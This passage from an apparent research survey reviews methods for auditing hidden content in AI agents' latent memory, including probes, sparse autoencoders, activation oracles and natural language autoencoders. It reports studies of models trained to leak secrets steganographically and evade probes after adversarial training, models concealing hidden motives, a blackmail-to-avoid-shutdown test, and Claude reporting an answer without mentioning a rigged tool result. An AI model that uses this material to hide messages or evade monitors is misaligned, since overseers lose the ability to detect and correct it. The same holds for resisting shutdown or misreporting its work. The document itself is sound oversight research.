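A much milder dependence of this kind appears in real compressed text. Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied xRAG, a system that compresses a retrieved document into a single memory token. They trained probes to predict whether compression had made the model fail on a question that it could answer from the full text. Probes given only the document's vectors averaged an AUC of about 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Probes also given the question's vectors averaged 0.72. Linear probes did about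 as well as neural ones, so nothing like XOR was involved.

### Detecting a 32-bit secret

In *Now You (Still) See Me* (June 2026), Westphal, Douglas and colleagues tested probes on models known to be hiding something. They trained five open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to leak a four-character secret from the prompt through the wording of an innocent-looking reply. A fixed rule divides the vocabulary into two groups, and each of the reply's 32 tokens encodes one bit by which group it belongs to. The models leaked the entire secret in 37.5% to 61.5% of their replies, through their output rather than through a memory.

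The team used probes to try to reconstruct a vector representing the secret from the model's internal states at four depths, rather than to classify replies as leaking or innocent. They combined the states from all 32 positions and reduced them to 256 numbers. One probe used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and the other was a small neural network with one hidden layer. For each depth, the team measured how closely the predicted vectors matched the true ones on new examples, and compared the result with that of the original model before it learned to leak. To avoid false positives, they flagged a model only if it exceeded the threshold at every depth.

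The ridge probe missed Qwen3-14B and the neural probe missed Llama-3.1-8B, but together they flagged all five models. The neural probe can represent more functions, yet it missed a model that the ridge probe caught, so an auditor has a reason to run a simple probe even when a more powerful one is available.

After adversarial training, all five models evaded both probes while still leaking the secret. Widening the neural probe made little difference, except for one model when the probe was very wide.

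Changing the prompts restored detection. The original test used varied requests, while the new one used a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and varied only the words in the two slots. As the share of template prompts in a batch of 2,000 increased, the secret became easier to extract. Both probes could again distinguish all five leaking models from their originals. The models conveyed individual bits about as accurately as before, so the probes had not improved merely because the models were leaking more.

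The paper's theory predicts this result. Let $S$ be the secret and $C$ the ordinary content of the reply. The theory divides the model's internal state into a part $N$ that depends only on incidental features of the prompt, such as its phrasing, and a remainder $U$. The secret is independent of $N$, and someone who knows the code can recover it from the reply with at most $\delta$ bits of uncertainty. Suppose the model hides so well that, for any given content, $U$ has the same distribution as in the original model, whatever the secret is. Then $U$ alone reveals nothing about the secret once the content is known, and

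$$I(S; N \mid U, C) \ge H(S \mid C) - \delta,$$

where $H(S \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the secret for someone who knows only the content. Nearly all of the secret is therefore available only from $U$ and $N$ together, with the phrasing acting like the random bit $r$ in the XOR example. If an auditor holds $r$ at 0, the stored bit $a$ equals the secret, and a probe can read it directly.

The template has a similar effect because it leaves fewer ways to phrase the request. If the remaining uncertainty about $N$, given $U$ and $C$, is at most $\eta$ bits, then

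$$I(S; U \mid C) \ge H(S \mid C) - \eta - \delta.$$

Four random printable characters have about 26 bits of uncertainty, although the code uses 32 bits to send them. If the template left 10 bits of variation in phrasing and $\delta$ were 1 bit, $U$ would have to contain at least 15 bits of information about the secret. The theorem does not guarantee that a small probe can extract those bits, so the experiment is needed to test whether one can. The theory also assumes that the internal state divides cleanly, which may not be true of real models.

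Making the prompts even more uniform did not improve the test. When the team varied only the secret and kept the rest of the prompt fixed, probes found a lot of information about the secret even in the original models, because it was part of the prompt and little else was changing. Relying on the raw probe score would therefore have wrongly flagged a model that was hiding nothing.

An auditor could try the same approach on an agent's memory by compressing many histories that are nearly identical except for one planted item. The comparison would need a model that compresses the same histories without hiding anything, and such a model is hard to certify for latent memory. The auditor would also have to guess what kind of item to plant, whereas Westphal and colleagues knew every secret and used it as a label.

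### Methods that need no labels

Sparse autoencoders try to break an activation into meaningful components without being told what to look for. They approximate a vector $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and only a few of the strengths $z_j$ are above zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. There are usually many more features than coordinates in $x$. An auditor can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to give it a name, such as "login credential".

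In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones. An autoencoder loses little accuracy by ignoring a feature that rarely appears, which is a serious weakness if an agent stores a sensitive fact in one memory out of a thousand.

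A test on activations from real language models compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some components at or near random values. The random versions did about as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their features were and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the components the model uses.

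Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in a full audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess them. An AI investigator could question each model and use one other tool. The autoencoder tool collected activations from 50 general prompts, listed the 50 strongest features at each position, and filtered out positions where the features had no common theme. This tool gave little benefit on any type of model. With conversation alone, the investigator identified 35.5% of the behaviours. With the best tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts for the target to continue, it identified 58.0%. These behaviours were in the models' weights, and general prompts may not have activated them, so the result does not directly measure how well autoencoders would work on stored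 memories.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but an audit that uses them may still need prior information about what is hidden. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes them among its methods for uncovering facts that a model refuses to reveal, such as the user's gender. The auditing model received prior information about the secret so that it could feasibly guess it in one turn.

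Anomaly detection looks for memories with unusual statistics. Belikova and colleagues measured statistics such as whether a few coordinates dominated each vector. These distinguished xRAG's compressed tokens from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.95, but predicted which compressed tokens had lost the answer to a question only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.58. The statistics could therefore identify a vector as a compressed memory without revealing much about its content. Because compressed tokens differ from ordinary ones, an auditor also should not assume that an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations will work on them.

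### Reading hidden steps from filler tokens

The most successful search without labels recovered calculations that models performed while processing meaningless text. In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks gave the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with filler such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The filler often improved accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy on systems of equations, for example, rose from 31% to 61%. The models also used the states they computed while processing the filler. When the team copied the cached states of the dots from one addition question to another, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers.

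To find the intermediate values, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to score every token in the vocabulary. They did this at each filler position in the second half of the model's layers, subtracted each token's average score across many questions, and added up the results. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second language model, the judge, and asked it to guess what the first model had been working on. The judge did not see the question or the answer.

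With the better of two judges, the correct intermediate values were among the top two guesses in 82–94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Without a judge, they were among the top two decoded tokens in 35–85% of cases. The difference shows how much the judge relied on context. For DeepSeek's sums of two facts, the judge found both values 82.3% of the time, but 36.4% when the team left only numbers in its list. When the team instead replaced the two correct values with random numbers, the judge still named the correct ones in 39.2% of cases, presumably by inferring them from words such as the names of elements.

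Several features of the experiment made the hidden content easy to find. Each intermediate value was a number or a name that the vocabulary could express, and the team could check the results against known correct values. The headline figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly. Nobody had trained the models to conceal their calculations. The logit lens also suits ordinary tokens because the model is already turning their activations into words. It supplies a linear probe for every token in the vocabulary, so it can miss anything that has no word or that can be read only by combining parts nonlinearly. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their investigator a logit lens, which helped as little as the sparse autoencoders did.

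Memory tokens are harder to probe because they don't have to resemble anything the model would say. *MemGen* (2025) grouped an agent's latent memory tokens by similarity and decoded them into text, but it still describes the memory as unreadable to humans. To learn what the groups did, the experimenters had to remove them and see how the agent's mistakes changed.

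## What verbalizers report and how far to believe them

A verbalizer is a language model that describes internal states, or answers questions about them, in words. The auditor does not have to choose a target in advance, so a verbalizer could find content that nobody has trained a probe to detect. For example, if an agent's memory records that a user approves changes without reading them, a good verbalizer might mention this unprompted. But a verbalizer writes fluent text whether or not the internal state supports it, so an auditor needs to know how often its reports are wrong and what they leave out.

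### Matching vectors to words

The oldest method requires no training. It compares each vector $z_i$ in a soft prompt with the embedding $E(w)$ of every word $w$ in the vocabulary and prints the nearest word:

$$\hat{w}_i = \arg\min_{w} \|z_i - E(w)\|.$$

*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) showed how misleading the nearest words can be. It trained soft prompts for classification tasks and added a penalty that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of a chosen text, which could be irrelevant or describe a different task. The nearest words then had a 94% token overlap with the chosen text, yet the soft prompts performed the original task within 2% of the best ones. This is possible because a vector can move a long way without changing its nearest word.

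InSPEcT, a method from 2024, addresses this problem by using the model's own layers to interpret the vectors. It inserts the soft prompt's internal representations into a second run of the model, inside a prompt that asks for a description of the task. The descriptions were often accurate, and became more faithful as the soft prompts got better at their tasks. But these soft prompts each stood for a general task, which is much easier to guess than the particular events a memory token has to stand for.

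### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to read. The question contains a placeholder token for each activation. After its second layer, the oracle rescales each activation $v_i$ and adds it to its own activation $h_i$ at the placeholder:

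$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

Training used about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a model's system prompt or yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, it predicted the words just before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels.

The team then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. In the Taboo test, a model gives hints about a secret word but has learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. On another model, which followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. Both tests required the oracles to generalise, because their training had not included activations from fine-tuned models.

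In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues published an improved training recipe in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They suspected that the original training questions encouraged vague answers and guesses, because the activations often did not contain the information needed to answer them. In the new recipe, a language model splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the later part. The question should be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from its activations. The new oracles also read five neighbouring layers instead of one. Together with smaller changes, these raised the score on the team's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The team says the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

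They also found that oracles based on Qwen models tended to answer "No" whatever the question. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. An auditor who asked whether a memory contained a password and recorded only the answer could mistake this bias for evidence that there was no password.

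### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor who asks questions still needs some idea of what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description without a question and can be trained without known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Anthropic published in May 2026.

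An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ in place of one word's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation $z$ of less than 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor (AR) reads only the explanation and predicts the original vector. After scaling all activations to length 1, training minimises the average squared error:

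$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\big].$$

An untrained copy of the model cannot interpret an activation given to it in place of a word, so the team began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and described what a language model would need to consider at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the descriptions.

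In each step of main training, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations and the reconstructor turns them back into vectors. Reinforcement learning then makes an explanation more likely if its reconstruction was close to the original activation, while ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's predictions closer to the original activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

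To judge an NLA, the team compares its error with $V$, the error of a system that always predicts the average activation $\bar{h}$. The share of $V$ that the NLA removes is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\big].$$

A score of 0 is equivalent to always predicting the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

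An NLA can report conclusions that the source text does not contain, unlike a decoder that recovers the text. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

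### What the training does not reward

A low reconstruction error does not mean that the explanation mentions everything important. Suppose an activation contains a secret bit $b$, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, along a direction $u$ of length 1:

$$h = r + \epsilon\, b\, u.$$

Here $r$ is the rest of the activation, unrelated to the bit, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the signal. The bit adds $\epsilon^2$ to the total variance. If that is 0.1% of the total, leaving the bit out of the explanation lowers the fraction of variance explained from, for example, 0.700 to 0.699. An NLA that explains 70% of the variance could miss 300 signals of this size.

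Yet such a signal may be easy to read. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, the average direction accounts for 0.024% of the variance, so this signal's share is about four times the average. If little else varies along $u$, a linear probe could recover the bit almost perfectly. The bit could also determine the agent's next action, because its effect on behaviour does not depend on its share of the variance.

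Some information earns no reward at all. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that when activations have length 1, the lowest possible error for a given explanation is

$$\min_{\|a\|=1} \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - a\|^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\big\|.$$

The error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. In the earlier password example, two coordinates have equal signs if the user changed the password and opposite signs if not. Scaled to length 1, the four possible vectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, $(-1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Without an explanation, their average is zero and the lowest possible error is 2. The explanation "the user changed the password" leaves only the first two vectors, but their average is also zero, so the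 error is still 2. The verbalizer would therefore get no reward for this explanation, even though it is exactly what the auditor wants to know.

The verbalizer also gains nothing by mentioning content that is the same in every memory, because the reconstructor can learn it as a constant. Scaling removes any information in the vector's length. Activation oracles rescale their inputs too, so neither tool could read a fact that an agent stored only in a vector's length.

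### Secrets that verbalizers have recovered

Despite these gaps in the objective, verbalizers have helped auditors find things that other tools missed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to please the reward models used in training. Its training data included synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of those models' biases. It exploited the biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and had learned to conceal why. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

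The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from just before the middle of the model mentioned the reward models' biases, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the motive. An auditor who had trained an NLA only for the later layer would have missed the motive.

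In September 2026, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues tested Anthropic's released NLAs on a version of the Taboo game in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They made twelve models by fine-tuning four open-weight models separately to hint at "moon", "ship" and "snow", then applied the original verbalizers without retraining them. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14–27% of token positions.

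In a control, models with different secret words received identical prompts that contained none of the three words. At positions in these prompts, the explanations named the model's own word 12–25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations, so the verbalizers were not just guessing from the text.

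In a long transcript, an auditor has many chances to find a secret that appears at one position in five, but a memory may have only a few vectors. If a memory token behaved like a transcript position, a single explanation would miss the secret 73–86% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that explanations can miss a suspicion Claude states openly. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and sampled explanations at 50 random positions in each response. Claude openly said it suspected a test more often than the explanations indicated that it did. This was partly because the statement took up only a small part of a long response, but the explanations did not mention the suspicion even right next to the statement.

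### Whether the explanations are in code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, as CycleGAN's two networks did. A person would then read an ordinary description while the reconstructor extracted something else from its wording. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained kept rising.

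Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in the finished NLAs by rewriting the explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French caused only small losses, which did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences caused a large loss, as did removing contradictory claims, but both changes also removed information, so the loss is not clear evidence of a code. The team has seen no steganography in its runs but thinks enough training would probably produce it.

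*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) repeated this kind of test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It measured how far a change to the text moved the reconstructed vector, as a percentage of the distance to the vector for a different conversation. A paraphrase by another model moved the vector by 2.1%, and shuffling the same words moved it by 15.2%. Word order normally carries meaning, so the effect of shuffling is not by itself evidence of a code. However, about 5% of the paraphrases moved the vector by more than 25%, and a person could not tell from the text which ones would.

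These results make it unlikely that a private code accounts for most of the reconstruction, but they do not rule out a small one. If word choice encoded hidden information accounting for 0.1% of the variance, paraphrasing would destroy that information but hardly change the average reconstruction.

### Answers from the text and from the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer may answer correctly without having read the answer from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined a standard test with questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer reading a Llama model's activations answered 64% of them correctly. The same Llama model scored 64% when it saw only the original text and the question. With a Ministral model, the text-only method scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%.

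To separate the two models' knowledge, the team taught a target model facts about invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The verbalizer, which had not learned these facts, answered none of the questions about them correctly. The team then taught the facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. The verbalizer answered 12–45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic, even though the target's activations could not have contained the answers.

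Verbalizers can do better than this. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning, and a control by Torrielli and colleagues rules out the text as the source of the secret words. But an auditor can't assume that a new result has the same explanation. As with a probe, the auditor can check this by testing how well a copy of the verbalizer answers from the declared content alone.

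### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain plainly wrong details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring positions, and the team recommends reading explanations for repeated themes instead of individual facts.

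That advice is hard to follow when the hidden content is an access key or a file path, because these consist entirely of details. It also doesn't suit a memory that stores a long passage as a single vector, because there may be no neighbouring vectors in which a claim could recur.

To measure the problem, Lek and colleagues used a second language model to split each explanation into claims and check them against the source text. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, the text did not support, or directly contradicted, 76–93% of the claims. In another test, the source passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation from one of the team's own retrained NLAs gave three other names and contradicted itself about which was correct.

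The explanations were still informative. Another judge, seeing only the explanation, picked the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore identify a passage even when most of its claims are unsupported.

Further training did not reduce the rate of false or unsupported claims in either study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open-weight models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. These results do not directly conflict, because the two teams used different models and judges.

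Checking a verbalizer's claims against the source text is least able to separate correct claims from inventions when the claims concern undeclared content, which interests the auditor most. For example, if an agent has concluded that its user does not read proposed changes, the check may mark the verbalizer's correct report of this as unsupported.

### Telling a true explanation from a false one

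Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could tell true explanations from false ones. The test scored each explanation by how closely the vector reconstructed from it matched the real activation. The reconstructor had two advantages over a human auditor, who doesn't know what the activation should encode and hasn't trained alongside the verbalizer.

For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the original explanation with explanations of eight other conversations, and the original won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change one, two or four claims in the original while keeping the text fluent. In one explanation, for instance, the model changed trademark law to copyright law. The original won only 56–64% of comparisons with these false versions, where guessing would win 50%. When one claim was changed, the original won 60.2%, with a 95% interval of 47–73%,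 which includes chance.

The angles between the vectors show why. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. One false claim adds 0.06 degrees to that error on average, while an explanation of a different conversation adds nearly 24. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim. The reconstructor therefore reacts more to changes in wording than to whether a claim is true.

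The test covers only one NLA, for a seven-billion-parameter model, and all the false claims concern the conversation, not what the model was planning or had concluded. Denamganaï treats claims about the conversation as the easiest case, since anyone can check them against the transcript. But an NLA might do better on plans if the activation encodes them more strongly than details of the conversation.

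Lek and colleagues cite an even more direct demonstration, an experiment on how an NLA's starting descriptions affect the result. Its researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start, then trained the NLA as usual on Qwen2.5-7B. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible as descriptions of the text. The normal NLA's share of plausible statements was also low, falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

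One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which makes the activation at that word much easier to predict. Invented statements may also vary with the original text in ways the reconstructor can learn. In either case, an auditor could not use the fraction of variance explained to decide which of the two NLAs to trust.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a successful reconstruction proves only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes what the activation does. The paper applies this to the finding that Claude suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's measure of this suspicion rose when the team made tests less realistic and fell when it made them more realistic, as expected. But an activation that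 represented only the artificial style of the prompt would have changed in the same way. An auditor who reads in an explanation that an agent "plans to hide the error" likewise can't be sure that the vector represents such a plan.

### Words that an oracle learns not to say

Training the verbalizer on the agent under suspicion, to familiarize it with that agent's activations, can make it worse at finding the secret, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026). Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, trained an activation oracle on each version, and asked the oracles to name the hidden words.

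| Oracle's training | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models that gave helpful hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game. When the models had also learned to refuse direct questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

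A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's internal states, even though the oracle gave a different answer. When the researchers removed the effect of oracle training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word rose again. The failure also depended on the word rather than the model under test. In a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but could find "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model showed the reverse.

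The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in the activations throughout training but was never the right answer to a training question. The same could happen with an agent's memory if it always contained the same hidden instruction. Torrielli and colleagues avoided this problem because their verbalizers were trained on the models before the models had a secret.

### Attempts to repair the tools

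Flow-NLA, which Lek and colleagues propose, changes what the verbalizer gets rewarded for. The reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \eta, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise, and has to remove the noise. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its explanation helps across many noise levels.

This fixes the password example. Suppose the true vector is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the noisy copy lies between it and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The explanation "the user changed the password" rules out the second vector, so the reconstructor can identify the first. With an ideal reconstructor, this explanation receives a reward of about one bit, compared with zero in an ordinary NLA. The new reward also measures information instead of variance, so in principle a clear signal with 0.1% of the variance could receive the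 same reward as a larger signal with the same number of bits. A one-bit signal would still have to compete with everything else that the explanation could mention.

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims without making the explanations much less useful. The table compares it with the NLAs that the team retrained by the standard method. The last two columns give a judge's accuracy at identifying properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, from the explanation alone.

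| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

In every model, more than 60% of the claims remained unsupported. Flow-NLA still rewards whatever wording helps to predict the activation, whether or not it is true. Denamganaï suggests adding a training term that rewards true explanations over false ones, but researchers would need to know which explanations are true.

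An easier safeguard is to ask an oracle the same question several times. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time when it read a single token's activation. When they took ten answers per case and accepted an answer only if at least eight of them agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. These figures imply that the filter discarded about 60% of the correct answers. The filter makes a positive finding much more credible, but an auditor can infer little about whether the secret is there when no answer is accepted.

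Reading more layers and tokens also helps. Bauer and colleagues' best oracles used five neighbouring layers, and on one task the original oracle's score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it read the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one. Reading more makes an auditor less likely to look in the wrong place, but it does not stop the oracle from inventing an answer.

### Using these tools on an agent's memory

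None of these studies tested an activation oracle or an NLA on an agent's memory tokens or on a KV cache kept after its source text was removed. The tools were trained on activations at ordinary words, usually from one layer or a few. InSPEcT comes closest in format because it was applied to soft prompts, which are also series of learned vectors in the model's input, but those vectors described tasks rather than an agent's history. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly useful for models that reason without words, but did not test this.

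These tools cannot be applied directly to a retained cache. In Qwen3-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, while a token's keys and values in one layer have 2,048 in total. An auditor would have to train a new verbalizer for keys and values or learn a conversion from them to activations. Describing the whole cache would also take many tokens. A 194-token summary leaves cached states at 6,984 combinations of token and layer, and the released NLAs average 130 tokens per explanation, so explaining every state would take about 900,000 tokens.

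The auditor could instead apply an existing verbalizer to the activations that the agent computes while it reads the memory. These activations are in the format the verbalizer expects, and they include whatever the agent has just retrieved. But they may not include an instruction that the agent won't need for another hundred steps, because nothing in the current step has caused the agent to retrieve it.

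A verbalizer may not be able to read memory tokens stored as final activations, even if they have the right length. Belikova and colleagues could distinguish xRAG's compressed tokens from ordinary ones by simple statistics, so a verbalizer would be reading inputs unlike those it was trained on. Torrielli and colleagues' results show that verbalizers can still work after some fine-tuning of the target model. Larger changes can make them fail. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer to read a Llama model's activations, its accuracy was 0–20% across six topics, compared with 41–84% for a Llama verbalizer.

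Training an NLA on the memory tokens themselves would remove this mismatch, but the warm start would need a description of each token's contents. The obvious choice, a summary of the source text, would train the verbalizer to report declared content. Reinforcement learning could later add undeclared content if it improved the reconstruction, but the experiment with false descriptions suggests that the starting descriptions continue to influence what an NLA writes.

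The explanation may also be too short to cover everything in a memory token. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from one specially optimised vector, which is about three times the length of the longest NLA explanation. Real memory tokens probably hold much less, but an explanation of a densely packed one would have to leave things out.

An auditor therefore faces a tradeoff between two kinds of verbalizer. A verbalizer trained before the agent learned to use latent memory can't have learned to ignore the hidden content in that memory, but it may be unable to read the vectors. Training on the agent's memories may produce a verbalizer that reads them well, but it could learn to ignore anything they all contain. Using both kinds would help if they failed on different content, but nobody has yet tested whether they do on latent memory.

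## Testing a memory by changing it

Reconstruction decoders, probes and verbalizers all need some way of reading the memory. An auditor who can run the agent can also change the memory, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent behaves differently. If it does, something in the memory affects the agent, whatever form that content takes.

### Five ways to change a memory

Suppose a coding agent has compressed its work into a summary with cached states and is about to choose its next step. The auditor can change this memory in several ways and compare each resulting run with one that uses the original memory.

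| Change | What the comparison measures | Likely false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the memory | The total value of the memory | Hidden content caused the loss, when the missing declared content explains it |
| Replace it with a neutral memory | The value of this memory over an uninformative one | The original content mattered, when the replacement did harm because it was unfamiliar |
| Swap in a memory from another task | The value of content specific to this task | The original memory helped a lot, when the wrong one misled the agent |
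| Rebuild it from its visible text | What the cached states add to the words | The states hold hidden content, when the model is only unused to rebuilt states |
| Edit one part | The effect of that part | The part holds nothing, when another part holds a copy |

Deletion is the least informative test for hidden content, because agents depend heavily on what their memories openly contain. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a plain long context replaced an active memory. Deletion can also give similar results for readable and unreadable content. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studied specialist agents that each held part of the evidence and reported to a coordinator. When the specialists passed on their KV caches, 10 of the coordinator's 21 correct answers depended on a single specialist,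 meaning that the answer was wrong without it. When they passed on short written statements, 7 of 16 did. The auditor has to leave the declared content in place to learn anything about undeclared content, as in the rebuilding test, where MEMENTO lost about 15 points.

A neutral replacement has to be something the agent can process normally. Vectors of zeros or random numbers contain no information about the task, but they may be unlike anything in the agent's training. In the text adventures used to test *Memorilla*, the agent completed an average of 18.6% of games with its full text history, 24.2% with trained memory vectors and 15.3% with untrained ones. An auditor who compared only the two kinds of vectors would credit the trained memory with 8.9 percentage points, but 3.3 of those points come from the untrained vectors lowering the agent's score below its full-text result. *Draft-KV*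 (2026), which examines messages between models, includes a less artificial replacement, the average of the caches from several mismatched messages.

The effect of an edit depends on what the auditor puts in. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an agent with a text memory of limited size. Corrupting details in 40% of the turns lowered the agent's final recall by 17 points, while random text had no measurable effect, even though it changed about as many of the turns that contained answers. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes a test on written reasoning. Accuracy at tracking coin flips fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance, when the experimenters fixed the model's learned code words in advance.

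Edits can also locate content. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* proposes starting with a message from another problem and restoring one part $C$ of the original. If $s$ measures how strongly the model favours the answer, the share of the effect that this part restores is

$$r(C) = \frac{s_{\text{restored}}(C) - s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{other}}}.$$

A value near 1 means that restoring this part alone brings back nearly the whole effect. The auditor should also remove the same part from the original memory, because the two tests can disagree. If the memory holds two copies of a fact, restoring either copy is enough, but removing only one has no effect. If it holds a secret split into two parts, as in the XOR example, removing either part destroys the secret, but restoring only one does not recover it. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*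 (2026) describes a simpler case in a cache passed between two models. A trained reader recovered a private fact 99.9% of the time from one segment of the cache, and 2.5% of the time when that segment was missing.

### Swapping caches between problems

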